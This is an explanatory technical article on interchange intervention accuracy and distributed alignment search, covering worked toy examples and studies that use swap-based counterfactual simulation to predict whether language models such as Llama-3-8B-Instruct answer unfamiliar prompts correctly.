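# Interchange intervention accuracy as a test of whether a human-level variable still matches a neural network's internals on new inputs

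## Swapping activations to test a claimed variable, on average and on one new input

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how well a simple, human-readable account of a neural network matches what goes on inside it. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks. Suppose someone claims that a group of numbers inside a price-comparing network records whether the price is above a lower bound. They can test this by running the network on two inputs, copying those numbers from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes as the claim implies. IIA is the share of such swaps that have the implied effect on the output.

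Researchers normally report interchange intervention accuracy as an average over familiar kinds of input, but people mostly want to rely on an explanation for inputs that nobody has checked. An introduction to the method from the Stanford AI Lab describes a similar problem with ordinary behavioral tests, whose limits show when a model is used in unfamiliar contexts and may behave unsystematically or with a bias. Explanations have the same weakness because the network could compute its answers differently on a new kind of input, perhaps still correctly, and the variable in the explanation would then no longer correspond to anything inside the network. A natural way to check is to run the swap test on the new input itself.

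### Causal models and swaps

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for computing each one from others. The rules also determine what happens when someone sets a variable by hand, overriding its own rule. A short program with named intermediate results is a causal model, and so is a neural network. The network's variables are its activations, the numbers its units take on while it processes an input, and its weights determine the rules. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares a high-level causal model, which has a few variables that people understand, to a network with thousands or millions of variables, most of which people don't understand.

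The Stanford AI Lab's example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two to get an intermediate sum, then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. On 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the high-level model on 1, 3, 5 again but set the intermediate sum to 9, it gives 9 + 5 = 14. If some hidden unit of the network plays the role of the intermediate sum, then copying that unit's activation from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5 should make the network output 14 too. Since 14 is the wrong answer for both inputs, a network that merely adds correctly would not produce it by accident.

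In this experiment 1, 3, 5 is the base input, the one that the network is running. The source input, 4, 5, 6, supplies the copied state. The operation is an interchange intervention, or swap for short. To write it down, let H be the high-level model and N the network. Let X be a variable in H, and Z the part of N's activations that supposedly plays the role of X. X(s) and Z(s) are the values that X and Z take on the source input s. For a base input b, the two swaps are

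H(b; X ← X(s)), the output of H on b with X set to X(s), and

N(b; Z ← Z(s)), the output of N on b with Z overwritten by Z(s).

The swap succeeds when the two outputs are equal. A network's raw output is a list of scores, so N(…) means that output translated into the terms of H, usually by taking the answer with the highest score. Exchanging the base and source gives a different experiment. With 4, 5, 6 as the base and 1, 3, 5 as the source, the predicted output is 4 + 6 = 10.

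This operation is also called activation patching or resampling ablation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that the copied value must be one that the network reaches on some actual input. We can then run H on the same input to find which value of X the copied state should represent. We could not determine this if we overwrote Z with arbitrary numbers.

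### Alignments and causal abstraction

An alignment is a claimed match between the variables of H and parts of the network. For each high-level variable X, it specifies a part Z and a translation from values of Z to values of X. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the main theoretical treatment, builds this translation from the inputs: the value Z takes on an input translates to the value X takes on the same input. If two inputs produce the same value of Z but different values of X, that value of Z would need two translations, so H is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

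When the match is perfect, H is a causal abstraction of N. With t for the translation from network terms to high-level terms, the requirement is that

t(N(b; i)) = H(t(b); t(i)) for every input b and every permitted intervention i.

Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) treat this agreement as the fundamental rule behind many notions of abstraction in the literature. The relevant version here is interchange abstraction, their term for the version that checks only states arising from the network's own runs.

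The equation must hold for every combination of base and source inputs, and even tiny problems have many combinations. Geiger and colleagues' example is a small network, with weights they set by hand, that takes four shapes and decides whether the first pair and the second pair are either both equal or both unequal. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. That makes 6,561 ordered pairs of base and source for a swap of one variable, and 531,441 combinations for a swap of both intermediate variables from separate sources. A program can check all of these and confirm that the equation always holds. A single exception would have refuted the abstraction. A language model has too many possible inputs for a program to check every combination.

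### Finding the alignment: distributed alignment search

Researchers must propose an alignment before they can test it, and the obvious proposals often fail. They used to match each variable with its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can go wrong, using a network with two hidden units that decides whether two bits are both 1. The hidden units, h1 and h2, hold the pair of bits rotated by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs.

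Suppose the claim is that h1 holds the first bit, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Changing the base's first bit to 1 should make the answer "true". But the swap combines the source's h1, about 0.60, with the base's h2, about 0.94. Their sum of 1.54 is below 1.8, so the network still answers "false" and the swap fails. If we undo the rotation first, the first number is exactly the first bit and the second number is exactly the second bit. Swapping the first number and then rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, so the network answers "true". Every swap succeeds under this alignment. The earlier low score came from looking for the variable along the wrong axis. A low score like this, where the variable does correspond to something in the internals, is a false alarm.

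Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduces, looks for a suitable rotation automatically. Let h(b) and h(s) be the activation vectors of some layer on the base and the source, each with n entries. The intervention goes as follows:

1. Rotate both vectors into a new coordinate system.
2. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's values.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network continue from there.

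The k coordinates span a linear subspace, a flat slice through the space of all possible activation vectors. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, compress the three steps into one formula. In standard matrix notation it amounts to

h′(b) = h(b) + R Rᵀ (h(s) − h(b)),

where R is an n-by-k matrix whose columns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. R Rᵀ picks out the part of the difference between source and base that lies in the subspace. Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value.

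To find R, DAS starts from a random rotation and improves it by gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction that also trains networks. The quantity it reduces is

the sum over training pairs (b, s) of CE( N(b; swap with R), H(b; X ← X(s)) ).

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the answer H predicts. This training changes only the rotation, while the network's weights and the rules of H stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and the size k.

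The gain over matching neurons directly can be large. On a version of the equality task with a trained network, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100% in a layer of 16 neurons, where the best alignment from an exhaustive search over groups of neurons reached 60%. One detail about these numbers deserves attention, though. Geiger and colleagues report them for the same data on which they fitted the rotation. Fitting R to make swaps succeed and then counting successful swaps is partly circular, and for a question about new inputs it is no evidence at all. The alignment has to stay fixed before the new input arrives. (In principle any invertible, differentiable map could replace the rotation, but a more flexible map also makes a good fit easier to get and less informative.)

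### What the average leaves open

With an alignment in hand, IIA is

IIA = the expected value, over pairs (b, s) from a distribution P, of 1{ N(b; Z ← Z(s)) = H(b; X ← X(s)) },

where 1{…} equals 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, take every ordered pair of inputs once. They add that in practice one usually samples pairs at random, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. The later theory leaves P open: it can be any distribution over the permitted interventions. It is also worth noticing that IIA compares final outputs only, while the strict definition of abstraction compares all the variables.

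Abstraction requires agreement under every permitted intervention. IIA relaxes this by measuring how often agreement occurs under a chosen sample of interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the theory, mentions a proposal by Beckers and colleagues to use the largest discrepancy over all interventions instead of an average. A small maximum would guarantee a small discrepancy in each individual case it covers. An average doesn't guarantee this, but it is much easier to estimate.

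How informative an IIA score is depends heavily on P. In the extreme case, P pairs each input only with itself. Copying a state onto itself changes nothing, so N(b; Z ← Z(b)) is the network's normal output and H(b; X ← X(b)) is the correct answer. IIA then equals ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note, and a network that is always right scores 100% under any alignment, even a nonsensical one. A similar but less obvious problem arises when two different inputs share the same value of X. H predicts no change for these pairs, so a site with no influence on the output also passes. A swap is informative when H predicts an output that differs from the one the base input would have given anyway.

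Ordinary accuracy, in turn, puts little constraint on IIA. The 2022 paper contains another small network, which decides whether two bits are both 1 and makes no errors on its four inputs. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, there are 32 swaps. Six of them fail, so the IIA is 81.25%.

An intermediate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an analysis is mostly right if 70% of swaps succeed, or whether the high-level model could still be completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, and tested several hypotheses about which partial sums each layer holds. In the early layers the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only the total was left. In between, the hypotheses about partial sums all got intermediate scores. Pîslar and colleagues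 conclude that the same layer represents different quantities for different inputs. If they are right, an intermediate IIA can be an average over inputs for which the hypothesis is true and inputs for which it is false.

A high average has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose that one of 1,000 inputs fails every swap with each of the others, both as base and as source, while all remaining swaps succeed. That makes 1,998 failures among a million ordered pairs, so IIA is 99.8% even though the explanation is useless for that one input. The average doesn't include inputs from outside the sample. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, likewise object that IIA gives little information about where a hypothesis is faithful, and they propose examining individual pairs of inputs.

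Even when IIA is 100%, the subspace may not contain the claimed variable. In the DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, a language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The claimed variable was whether one word entails the other, as "taxi" entails "car". Swaps in layer 9 succeeded every time. A second rotation then split the aligned subspace almost perfectly into two parts, each holding the identity of one word. The subspace therefore stored the two words rather than the relation between them, and the rest of the network could still work out the relation. This makes no difference to IIA on the words in the data, but it could make a big difference on a pair of words that the later layers handle badly.

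### Testing one input in two directions

To say something about a single input x, one can hold it fixed and vary only its partners. The partners come from a reference set R (a set of inputs here, unrelated to the rotation matrix), made up of familiar inputs on which the alignment has already passed the test. Call the resulting shares the per-input IIA of x. There are two:

- x as source: the share of inputs r in the reference set for which N(r; Z ← Z(x)) = H(r; X ← X(x)).
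- x as base: the share of inputs r in the reference set for which N(x; Z ← Z(r)) = H(x; X ← X(r)).

When x is the source, the swap puts its internal state into a run on a familiar input. Earlier swaps have established that the later layers of such a run treat Z as X, so if the outputs are now wrong, the transplanted state probably does not carry the value of X in the usual form. When x is the base, the swap puts the state from a familiar input into the run on x. That state is known to carry X, so a failure suggests a problem in the rest of the computation. On x, the network may not use Z, or may combine it with other information in a way that H does not describe.

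The results form a table with one row for each source, one column for each base, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. IIA over all pairs is the average of the whole table. The per-input scores of x are the average of its row and the average of its column. If x is new, it adds a row and a column to the table.

The test can be applied to a new input x only if H makes a prediction for it. This requires knowing the value of X on x and having a rule in H for what the output should be when X changes there. The network should also answer x correctly without a swap, which takes one extra run to check. Li and colleagues drop all inputs that the network gets wrong before they begin, because a failed swap on one of them might only reflect a failure at the task.

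Existing work uses both swap directions but tends to merge their results. Li and colleagues count a pair of inputs as consistent only if the swap succeeds both ways. Pîslar and colleagues give each pair a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of its two swaps succeed. Either rule is sensible for mapping a large set of inputs. But when diagnosing one input, it is most useful to know which swap succeeded, and neither rule records that, as a small example shows.

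### A worked example

The example is an idealized version of a toy task from Li and colleagues, who trained a network on it and found a site with an IIA of about 0.78. An input consists of three bits, o1, o2 and o3, each independently true with probability one half. The correct output is

o5 = (o1 and o2) or o3.

Write o4 for the intermediate result "o1 and o2". It is true for a quarter of the inputs.

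Someone claims that a certain site in the network holds o5, the finished answer. In fact the site holds only o3. The network keeps o4 somewhere else and combines the two at the end. After a swap, the site contains the source's o3 while o4 still comes from the base, so the network outputs

o4(base) or o3(source).

The claim implies that the output should be o5(source), whatever the base is. There are eight inputs and 64 ordered pairs. If o3 is true on the source, both expressions are true and the swap succeeds. If o3 is false on the source, the network outputs o4(base) and the claim predicts o4(source), so the swap succeeds only when base and source agree on o4. That happens with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%. In total,

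IIA = ½ × 100% + ½ × 62.5% = 81.25%,

or 52 successes out of 64. (The match with the 2022 network's score is a coincidence.) By contrast, the true account, "the site holds o3", passes all 64 swaps. The network is perfectly orderly, and the failures belong to the claim.

Per-input scores, with all eight inputs as partners, show how uneven the 81.25% is:

| Kind of input | Number of inputs | IIA as source | IIA as base |
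|---|---|---|---|
| o4 false, o3 false | 3 | 75% | 87.5% |
| o4 false, o3 true | 3 | 100% | 87.5% |
| o4 true, o3 false | 1 | 25% | 62.5% |
| o4 true, o3 true | 1 | 100% | 62.5% |

When an input is the source, its score depends on both o3 and o4. If o3 is true, the input always passes. If both are false, it passes when the base also has o4 false, as three in four bases do. If only o4 is true, it passes with the remaining quarter of bases, where o4 is also true. When the input is the base, its score depends only on o4.

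Suppose the researcher has only seen inputs with o4 false. On these six inputs, o5 and o3 are always equal, so the false claim "the site holds o5" passes all 36 swaps and IIA is 100%. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better search for alignments would reveal the error, because the false claim and the true one lead to identical predictions on these inputs. The researcher then gets two new inputs, both with o4 true, and uses the six familiar inputs as the reference set.

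The new input with o3 false has the correct output "true" because of o4. Using it as the source puts the state "o3 is false" into familiar runs where o4 is also false. The network then outputs "false" every time, while the claim predicts "true", so the score is 0%, the clearest failure the test can show. The same state of the site also corresponds to two different values of o5, since it occurred when o5 was false on the familiar inputs but occurs when o5 is true on the new one.

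For the new input with o3 true, the score as a source is 100%. Its site holds "true", the claim expects "true", and every familiar run gives the predicted output after the swap. But the site still holds o3, not o5, and the two happen to have the same value on this input. This is a false pass, a high score where the variable does not correspond to the internals. Adding more familiar partners would not expose it, since they all give the same result.

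Running the new inputs as bases does expose it. Both have o4 true, so the network outputs "true" whatever is swapped in at the site. The claim predicts that the output will match the value of o5 on the familiar source, which is true for three of the six sources, so both inputs score 50%. The site has lost all influence on the output and scores 50% only because half of the predictions are "true", so the score isn't evidence of partial success. The individual outputs show this more clearly than the percentage because they never change.

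The network's ordinary answers are correct on the familiar inputs and on both new ones, so monitoring its behavior would not reveal the problem. Pairing each input with itself would not reveal it either, since those swaps all succeed. Swaps between the two new inputs also succeed, because the network outputs "true", as the claim predicts. The claim fails only in swaps between a familiar input and a new one, so the partners for a new input should be familiar inputs.

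Averaging each new input's scores as base and as source would obscure these results. The new input with o3 false would get 25% and the one with o3 true would get 75%, although the network treats them in exactly the same way. The two inputs get the same score only when they are used as bases.

The base direction can also give a false pass, so it is not enough on its own. Imagine a network that stores o5 at a site on familiar inputs and reads its answer from there. On new inputs it leaves the site blank and stores o5 in a backup location, which it reads only when the site is blank and which always holds "false" on familiar inputs. Without swaps, every answer is again correct. When a new input is the base, it passes every swap because the state copied from a familiar input fills the blank and the network reads it as usual. When a new input is the source, the swap copies a blank into a familiar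 run, so the network reads the backup there and outputs "false" even when o5 was true on the new input. Only the source direction shows that the new input's own state at the site does not carry the variable.

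## Testing unfamiliar prompts one at a time: five tasks in Llama-3-8B-Instruct

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct trial so far of swaps on individual new inputs. The researchers copied part of the internal state from an unfamiliar prompt into runs on familiar prompts and counted how often the outputs changed as a causal model implied. They used this score to predict whether the answer to the unfamiliar prompt was correct. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2024.

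On a poster for the study, Huang and colleagues argue that a model that solves a task probably has a systematic way of doing so, which a causal model can describe. If the same mechanism is at work on a new prompt, they reason, the model probably gets that prompt right too. They therefore use the match between variable and internals to predict whether the model's answers are correct, and they can directly check only the answers.

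### Counterfactual simulation

Huang and colleagues call their swap test counterfactual simulation. It goes as follows:

1. Run the model on familiar prompts and keep the ones it answers correctly. These form the verified set.
2. Use distributed alignment search (DAS) on the verified set to find a subspace that plays the role of the chosen variable. The training data are 10,000 random pairs of correctly answered prompts. After this step the alignment stays fixed.
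3. Run the test prompt, and record both its answer and its state in the subspace.
4. Copy this state into the runs on k prompts from the verified set.
5. For each of these runs, use the causal model to work out what the output should be if the variable has the value that the test prompt's own answer implies.
6. Take the share of runs that give this output. A high share predicts that the model answered the test prompt correctly.

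One of the study's tasks is to complete a sentence with the right name. Suppose the test prompt mentions Li Qingzhao and Ouyang Xiu, both in Chinese characters, and then says that Li Qingzhao decided to give a computer to someone. The model answers "Ouyang Xiu", the second name. In the causal model, a position variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name, so its value here should be "second". Now take a verified prompt in which Anna and Mark are at work and Mark gives something away. The normal answer is "Anna". If the state from the Chinese prompt really carries "second", copying it into this run should make the model answer "Mark". That is the wrong answer to the verified prompt, so the swap is informative. (If both positions are equally common, half of all random partners already have the second name as their answer, and swaps into them reveal little.)

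In the notation of the previous section, with x as the test prompt and b₁ to b_k as the verified prompts, the score is

score(x) = (1/k) × the sum over i of 1{ N(bᵢ; Z ← Z(x)) = H(bᵢ; X ← v) },

where v is the value of X implied by the answer N(x). This is almost the per-input IIA of x as a source. The difference is that per-input IIA uses the value X ought to have on the new prompt, while v comes from the model's answer, whether or not it is right. For predicting correctness this is sensible, because anyone who already knew the right value could simply look at the answer. The two scores are the same whenever v happens to be the right value.

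This version requires a rule for reading the answer out of the model's text. A simpler version instead averages the log-probabilities that the model gives to the first few words of the expected output. The choice between them matters a lot when the model answers in free text.

The price task is more complicated because its causal model has two variables. The model has to decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds, so one variable stands for "above the lower bound" and the other for "below the upper bound". If the model says "yes" to the test prompt, both should be true. To check the lower bound, Huang and colleagues copy the corresponding state into a verified prompt where the price is too low, which should change its "no" to "yes". They check the upper bound in the same way, using a verified prompt where the price is too high. A "no" is ambiguous because the price could be too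 low or too high, so they copy each state in turn into a verified prompt with a price inside the bounds and look for the one that changes "yes" to "no". They also observed that the model may take a shortcut when the price fails the lower bound, answering "no" without checking the upper one. On such prompts the second variable would correspond to nothing in the network, even though the prompts are familiar and the answers are right.

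### Averaging over backgrounds

A single swap is not enough because the output depends on more than the copied state. Call everything else in the run the background, B. Ideally the output Y would depend only on the variable V that comes just before it in the causal model. In practice the background also has some influence, and Huang and colleagues remove it by averaging:

P(Y | V) = Σ_B P(Y | V, B) P(B | V) = E_B[ P(Y | V, B) ].

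The first step follows from ordinary probability theory. The second replaces the backgrounds that normally accompany V with backgrounds drawn from the whole verified set. This is allowed because the swap combines a state from one prompt with a background from another, so the two are independent by construction.

The average measures how reliably the copied state determines the output across many familiar backgrounds. A state that clearly represents "second" should work in nearly all of them, but a faint or distorted one might work only in some. The average doesn't include the test prompt's own background, so finding a fault there requires also using the prompt as a base.

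### Value probing and the costs

Value probing is a variant that takes less compute because it reads the state without swapping it. A simple classifier learns from the verified set which states in the same DAS subspace go with which value of the variable. The score for a new prompt is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. A probability of 98% for "second" suggests the answer is right, while 55% is a reason to doubt it.

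Huang and colleagues suggest that confidence may be low because the state lies close to the boundary between two values, or because it lies outside the region that familiar states occupy. The first reason fits a linear classifier well. The second is less certain, because linear classifiers become more confident farther from the boundary, so a state far from all familiar ones can still get 99%. Value probing also cannot show that the model uses the state on the new prompt, since it relies on the swaps that located the subspace on familiar prompts.

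The study compares both methods with two standard ones. Confidence scores use the probability that the model gives to its own answer. Correctness probes are classifiers that learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones based on internal activations. The requirements are quite different:

| Method | Training | Examples of wrong answers | Pairs for swaps | Generated text | Forward passes per prompt |
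|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | no | no | no | yes | N |
| Correctness probe | yes | yes | no | sometimes | 0.5 to N |
| Counterfactual simulation | only to find the variable | no | yes | yes | N × K |
| Value probing | yes | no | only to find the variable | sometimes | 0.5 to N |

N is the number of tokens (words or word pieces) the model generates, and K is the number of verified partners. A probe can take half a forward pass because it needs only the earlier layers. Counterfactual simulation takes K times the normal computation. In the price task, the study scores up to 98 tokens of the model's answer, so 16 partners would require 1,568 forward passes for one prompt. The paper doesn't state how many partners it used, but Huang and colleagues left out counterfactual simulation for the larger Llama-3-70B because it required too much computation.

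Neither of the new methods needs wrong answers for training. This is useful for a new kind of input, because people may not have collected any wrong answers for it yet.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

For each of five tasks, the study has one set of familiar prompts and two shifts:

- In the name task, the familiar prompts use common US names. One shift replaces them with the names of ancient Chinese poets in Chinese characters. The other turns the prompt into a short story and asks which character probably receives the object.
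- In the price task, one shift replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. The other adds typos and stray symbols, such as "b/t" for "between".
- In the city task, the model fills in the country of a city after seeing an example. One shift translates the field names and uses a Japanese city as the example. The other gives two examples that are both in Suriname, although the city in question is somewhere else. The variable is the country.
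- The fourth task is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. The variable is the position of the chosen option. One shift changes the labels from A, B, C and D to Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta, and the other adds a fifth option that reads "The correct answer is A". (For this shift, the study excludes questions to which A is the right answer.)
- In the last task, the instructions tell the model to pretend it doesn't know the Harry Potter books, and then the user asks which book a passage comes from. An answer counts as correct if it doesn't give the book away, and the variable is whether to refuse. One shift uses longer passages. The other rewords the question and tells the model to begin its answer with "Book:".

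None of the shifts changes how one should solve the task, so a systematic solution for dollars works for lira too. This is one reason Huang and colleagues define "unfamiliar" relative to the mechanism. The other is that they can't see Llama's training data, which may well include text resembling some of the shifted prompts.

Two selection rules affect what the results mean. The study prioritizes shifts that noticeably lower the model's accuracy, because otherwise there would be few wrong answers to predict. It also keeps only prompts for which fewer than 10% of the outputs are invalid, for example because the model misunderstood the task, and removes the remaining invalid outputs. This filtering makes sense for measuring correctness, but a model that has misunderstood the task is probably not using the usual variable, so the data exclude some of the clearest cases where that variable fails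 to match the model's internals.

The measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt the model answered correctly has a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt it answered wrongly, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUC needs no cutoff between high and low scores, so methods with different scales are easy to compare.

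The model answers half of the prompts in each test set correctly. This doesn't bias AUC, but it would make alarms look more reliable than they are in normal use. Suppose a cutoff flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Then 80% of the flagged answers would be wrong in a balanced set, but only about 14% would be wrong on the longer Harry Potter passages, where the model is right 96% of the time.

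### Results on the shifted prompts

On familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation works well but is not clearly better than the alternatives. Its AUC on names is 0.999, compared with 0.935 for the best confidence score. But on prices, a correctness probe on the last token of the prompt beats it by 0.955 to 0.907, and on MMLU, simple confidence beats it by 0.810 to 0.785.

The ranking of the methods changes under the shifts. For each shift, the table gives the AUC of the confidence score with the best average, the highest AUC of any confidence score or probe without causal information, and the AUCs of the two new methods. Counterfactual simulation here uses the version that reads out the answer.

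| Shift | Model's accuracy | Confidence score | Best rival on this shift | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Prices: typos | 96% → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Names: Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Names: story | 98% → 71% | 0.650 | 0.749 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| Cities: other language | 90% → 86% | 0.874 | 0.908 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
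| Cities: Suriname examples | 90% → 72% | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: new labels | 65% → 60% | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| MMLU: extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer | 97% → 96% | 0.626 | 0.931 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.649 | 0.772 |
| Average | | 0.723 | 0.798 | 0.745 | 0.862 |

Counterfactual simulation performs best on eight of the ten shifts. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84%, which corresponds to the gap of about 0.14 between 0.862 and 0.723. The comparison uses a single confidence score for all ten shifts, which is fair for someone who must choose a method in advance. Choosing the best rival for each shift in hindsight would reduce the gap to about 0.06.

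Counterfactual simulation beats the best rival by an average of 0.14 on names and prices, where interpretability researchers had already worked out the mechanism, but by only 0.015 on the other three tasks, where they know only part of it. Two of the eight wins, on typos and on the reworded Harry Potter question, are smaller than the variation between the study's three random splits of the data.

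The most striking result is on the name task, where nearly every correct answer gets a higher score than nearly every wrong one, even with Chinese names. The alignment was found using only prompts with US names, so the copied states carry the position variable across a large change of vocabulary. On the story version, the AUC falls to 0.815, which is still better than the alternatives, but the rewording makes the test much less reliable.

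On the task with prices in lira, the result depends heavily on how one reads the output. The version that averages log-probabilities scores only 0.624, about the same as ordinary confidence. The swaps evidently contain useful information, but the exact wording of a long answer obscures it. Applying the test to free text therefore requires a reliable way to extract the answer.

The MMLU results are weak, and Huang and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Law and algebra questions have little in common except the multiple-choice format. The causal model covers how the network turns an option's position into an answer, but not how it chose that option. A state that clearly represents "second option" will work when patched into other questions, whether or not the second option was right.

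In the city task, counterfactual simulation gains an advantage over confidence as the shift gets larger. Besides Suriname, the study tried six other countries for the two examples. With cities in Vietnam, the model's accuracy is 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both get an AUC of about 0.93, so the extra forward passes improve the AUC little when the shift is small. With cities in Suriname, accuracy falls to 72% and the best confidence score's AUC drops to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stays at 0.931.

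The study also trained correctness probes on the variable's site. These average 0.781 across the shifts, compared with 0.714 for probes on the last token of the prompt, so part of the benefit comes from knowing which site to probe. Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that only features the model actually uses can reliably predict its behavior. An earlier toy study, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), is a counterexample to the strongest form of this view. It trained small networks to classify strings of parentheses and found that observing their attention patterns was enough to predict their behavior on unfamiliar strings.

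### A second trial, on code

The closest follow-up had more mixed results. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both methods to two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then answered "yes" or "no" to whether each one was correct. This verdict was the variable. As in the original study, the new case was always the source. Campos and colleagues copied its state into 16 verified cases and measured how consistently the model then gave the new case's verdict on them.

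They learned the alignment on programs in one language and tested it on programs in another, using Python, C++ and Java. The programming problems in the test were new as well. The table shows the AUC for predicting whether the verdict was right, averaged over the languages:

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
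| Confidence score | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

On Qwen3-Coder, the new methods lose much less performance than the probe when the language changes. Value probing beats the best alternative for each pair of languages by 0.042 on average, with a margin of error of 0.021. On gpt-oss, neither method has a statistically significant lead. The advantage that Huang and colleagues found therefore carried over to one of the two models.

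Campos and colleagues also tested a harder change, from one benchmark to another. They used LiveCodeBench, which has programming puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. When Qwen3-Coder's alignment came from the puzzles and was tested on the practical tasks, counterfactual simulation scored 0.453, slightly worse than chance. In the other direction it scored 0.680, about as good as confidence. No method reliably predicted the correctness of verdicts across benchmarks for either model.

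Value probing did as well as counterfactual simulation on Qwen3-Coder, whereas it did much worse on average in the original study. If the Qwen3-Coder result holds elsewhere, researchers could use DAS once and then skip the swaps on new inputs. The predictions would then take less compute, although finding each subspace took several GPU hours. However, the swaps are the only part of the procedure that tests the new state's effect on the output.

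### High IIA with little predictive power

If the two goals coincide, a better alignment should also predict correctness better. Huang and colleagues compared the two on the name and city tasks, varying the site and the subspace size. In general, AUC rises with IIA, but the relation disappears as IIA approaches 100%, and some sites in early layers have high IIA but predict correctness poorly. They think the model easily computes the states at these early sites whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

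The city task suggests how this could happen. An early layer might store which city the prompt is about, before the model has retrieved the country. Copying that state into another prompt would replace one city with another, and the later layers would look up the new city's country. Most swaps would succeed even though the site doesn't contain the country. The same thing happened with BERT, where a subspace that supposedly held a relation between two words actually held the words. For cities, the study's chosen subspace has 1,024 dimensions, a quarter of that layer's activations for one token, so it has room for much more than a country.

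Campos and colleagues found an even clearer gap in gpt-oss. In layers 17 to 21, between 91% and 95% of swaps produced the intended verdict, but value probing in the same subspaces got an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than with random subspaces. Two earlier layers predicted better, though their IIA was just 54% to 64%. On Qwen3-Coder, subspaces with an IIA of about 95% did predict well, so IIA alone can't distinguish these cases.

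These findings are compatible because a state can control a decision without containing any sign of whether the decision is right. Predicting correctness is therefore a different task from confirming a variable. Both studies chose their layers with predictive performance in mind, so the claimed variable may match the internals better at other sites.

### From correct answers back to the variable

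The studies score each method by whether the model's answers are right. Using their results as evidence about the variable means assuming that right answers go with an intact mechanism and wrong answers with a broken one, and either assumption can be wrong.

Suppose the model wrongly places a Peruvian city in Bolivia. Its state at the city's name clearly represents "Bolivia", and its answer is "Bolivia". When we copy that state into verified prompts, the model answers "Bolivia" on all of them too. The test prompt gets a perfect score because the expected output comes from the model's own wrong answer. The score therefore wrongly predicts a correct answer, although the state still plays the role of "country", with the wrong value. Per-input IIA reveals the error because it compares this value with the true country.

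A wrong answer with a low score can mislead in the opposite way. The state may correctly represent "Peru", but a later step goes wrong and the model answers "Bolivia". After the swap, the model will answer "Peru" on the verified prompts. The test counts only "Bolivia" as correct, so the score is low even though the state represented the variable correctly.

The most important case is a right answer with a low score. On prices in lira, for example, the model might store the result of the comparison in a different subspace and still answer correctly. The swaps would then fail, and counterfactual simulation would predict a wrong answer, which the AUC counts as an error. But for someone who wants to know whether the explanation still applies, the low score is correct, because the mechanism has changed. A method could therefore detect changed mechanisms very well and have a poor AUC, if the model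 often still answers correctly after the mechanism changes.

AUC also doesn't measure how high the scores are. Suppose right answers score around 95% on familiar prompts and 60% on unfamiliar ones, while wrong answers score around 40% and 20%. The scores could rank right answers above wrong ones equally well in both settings, so AUC might not change. But a fall from 95% to 60% on correctly answered prompts would be a strong sign that the alignment no longer fits.

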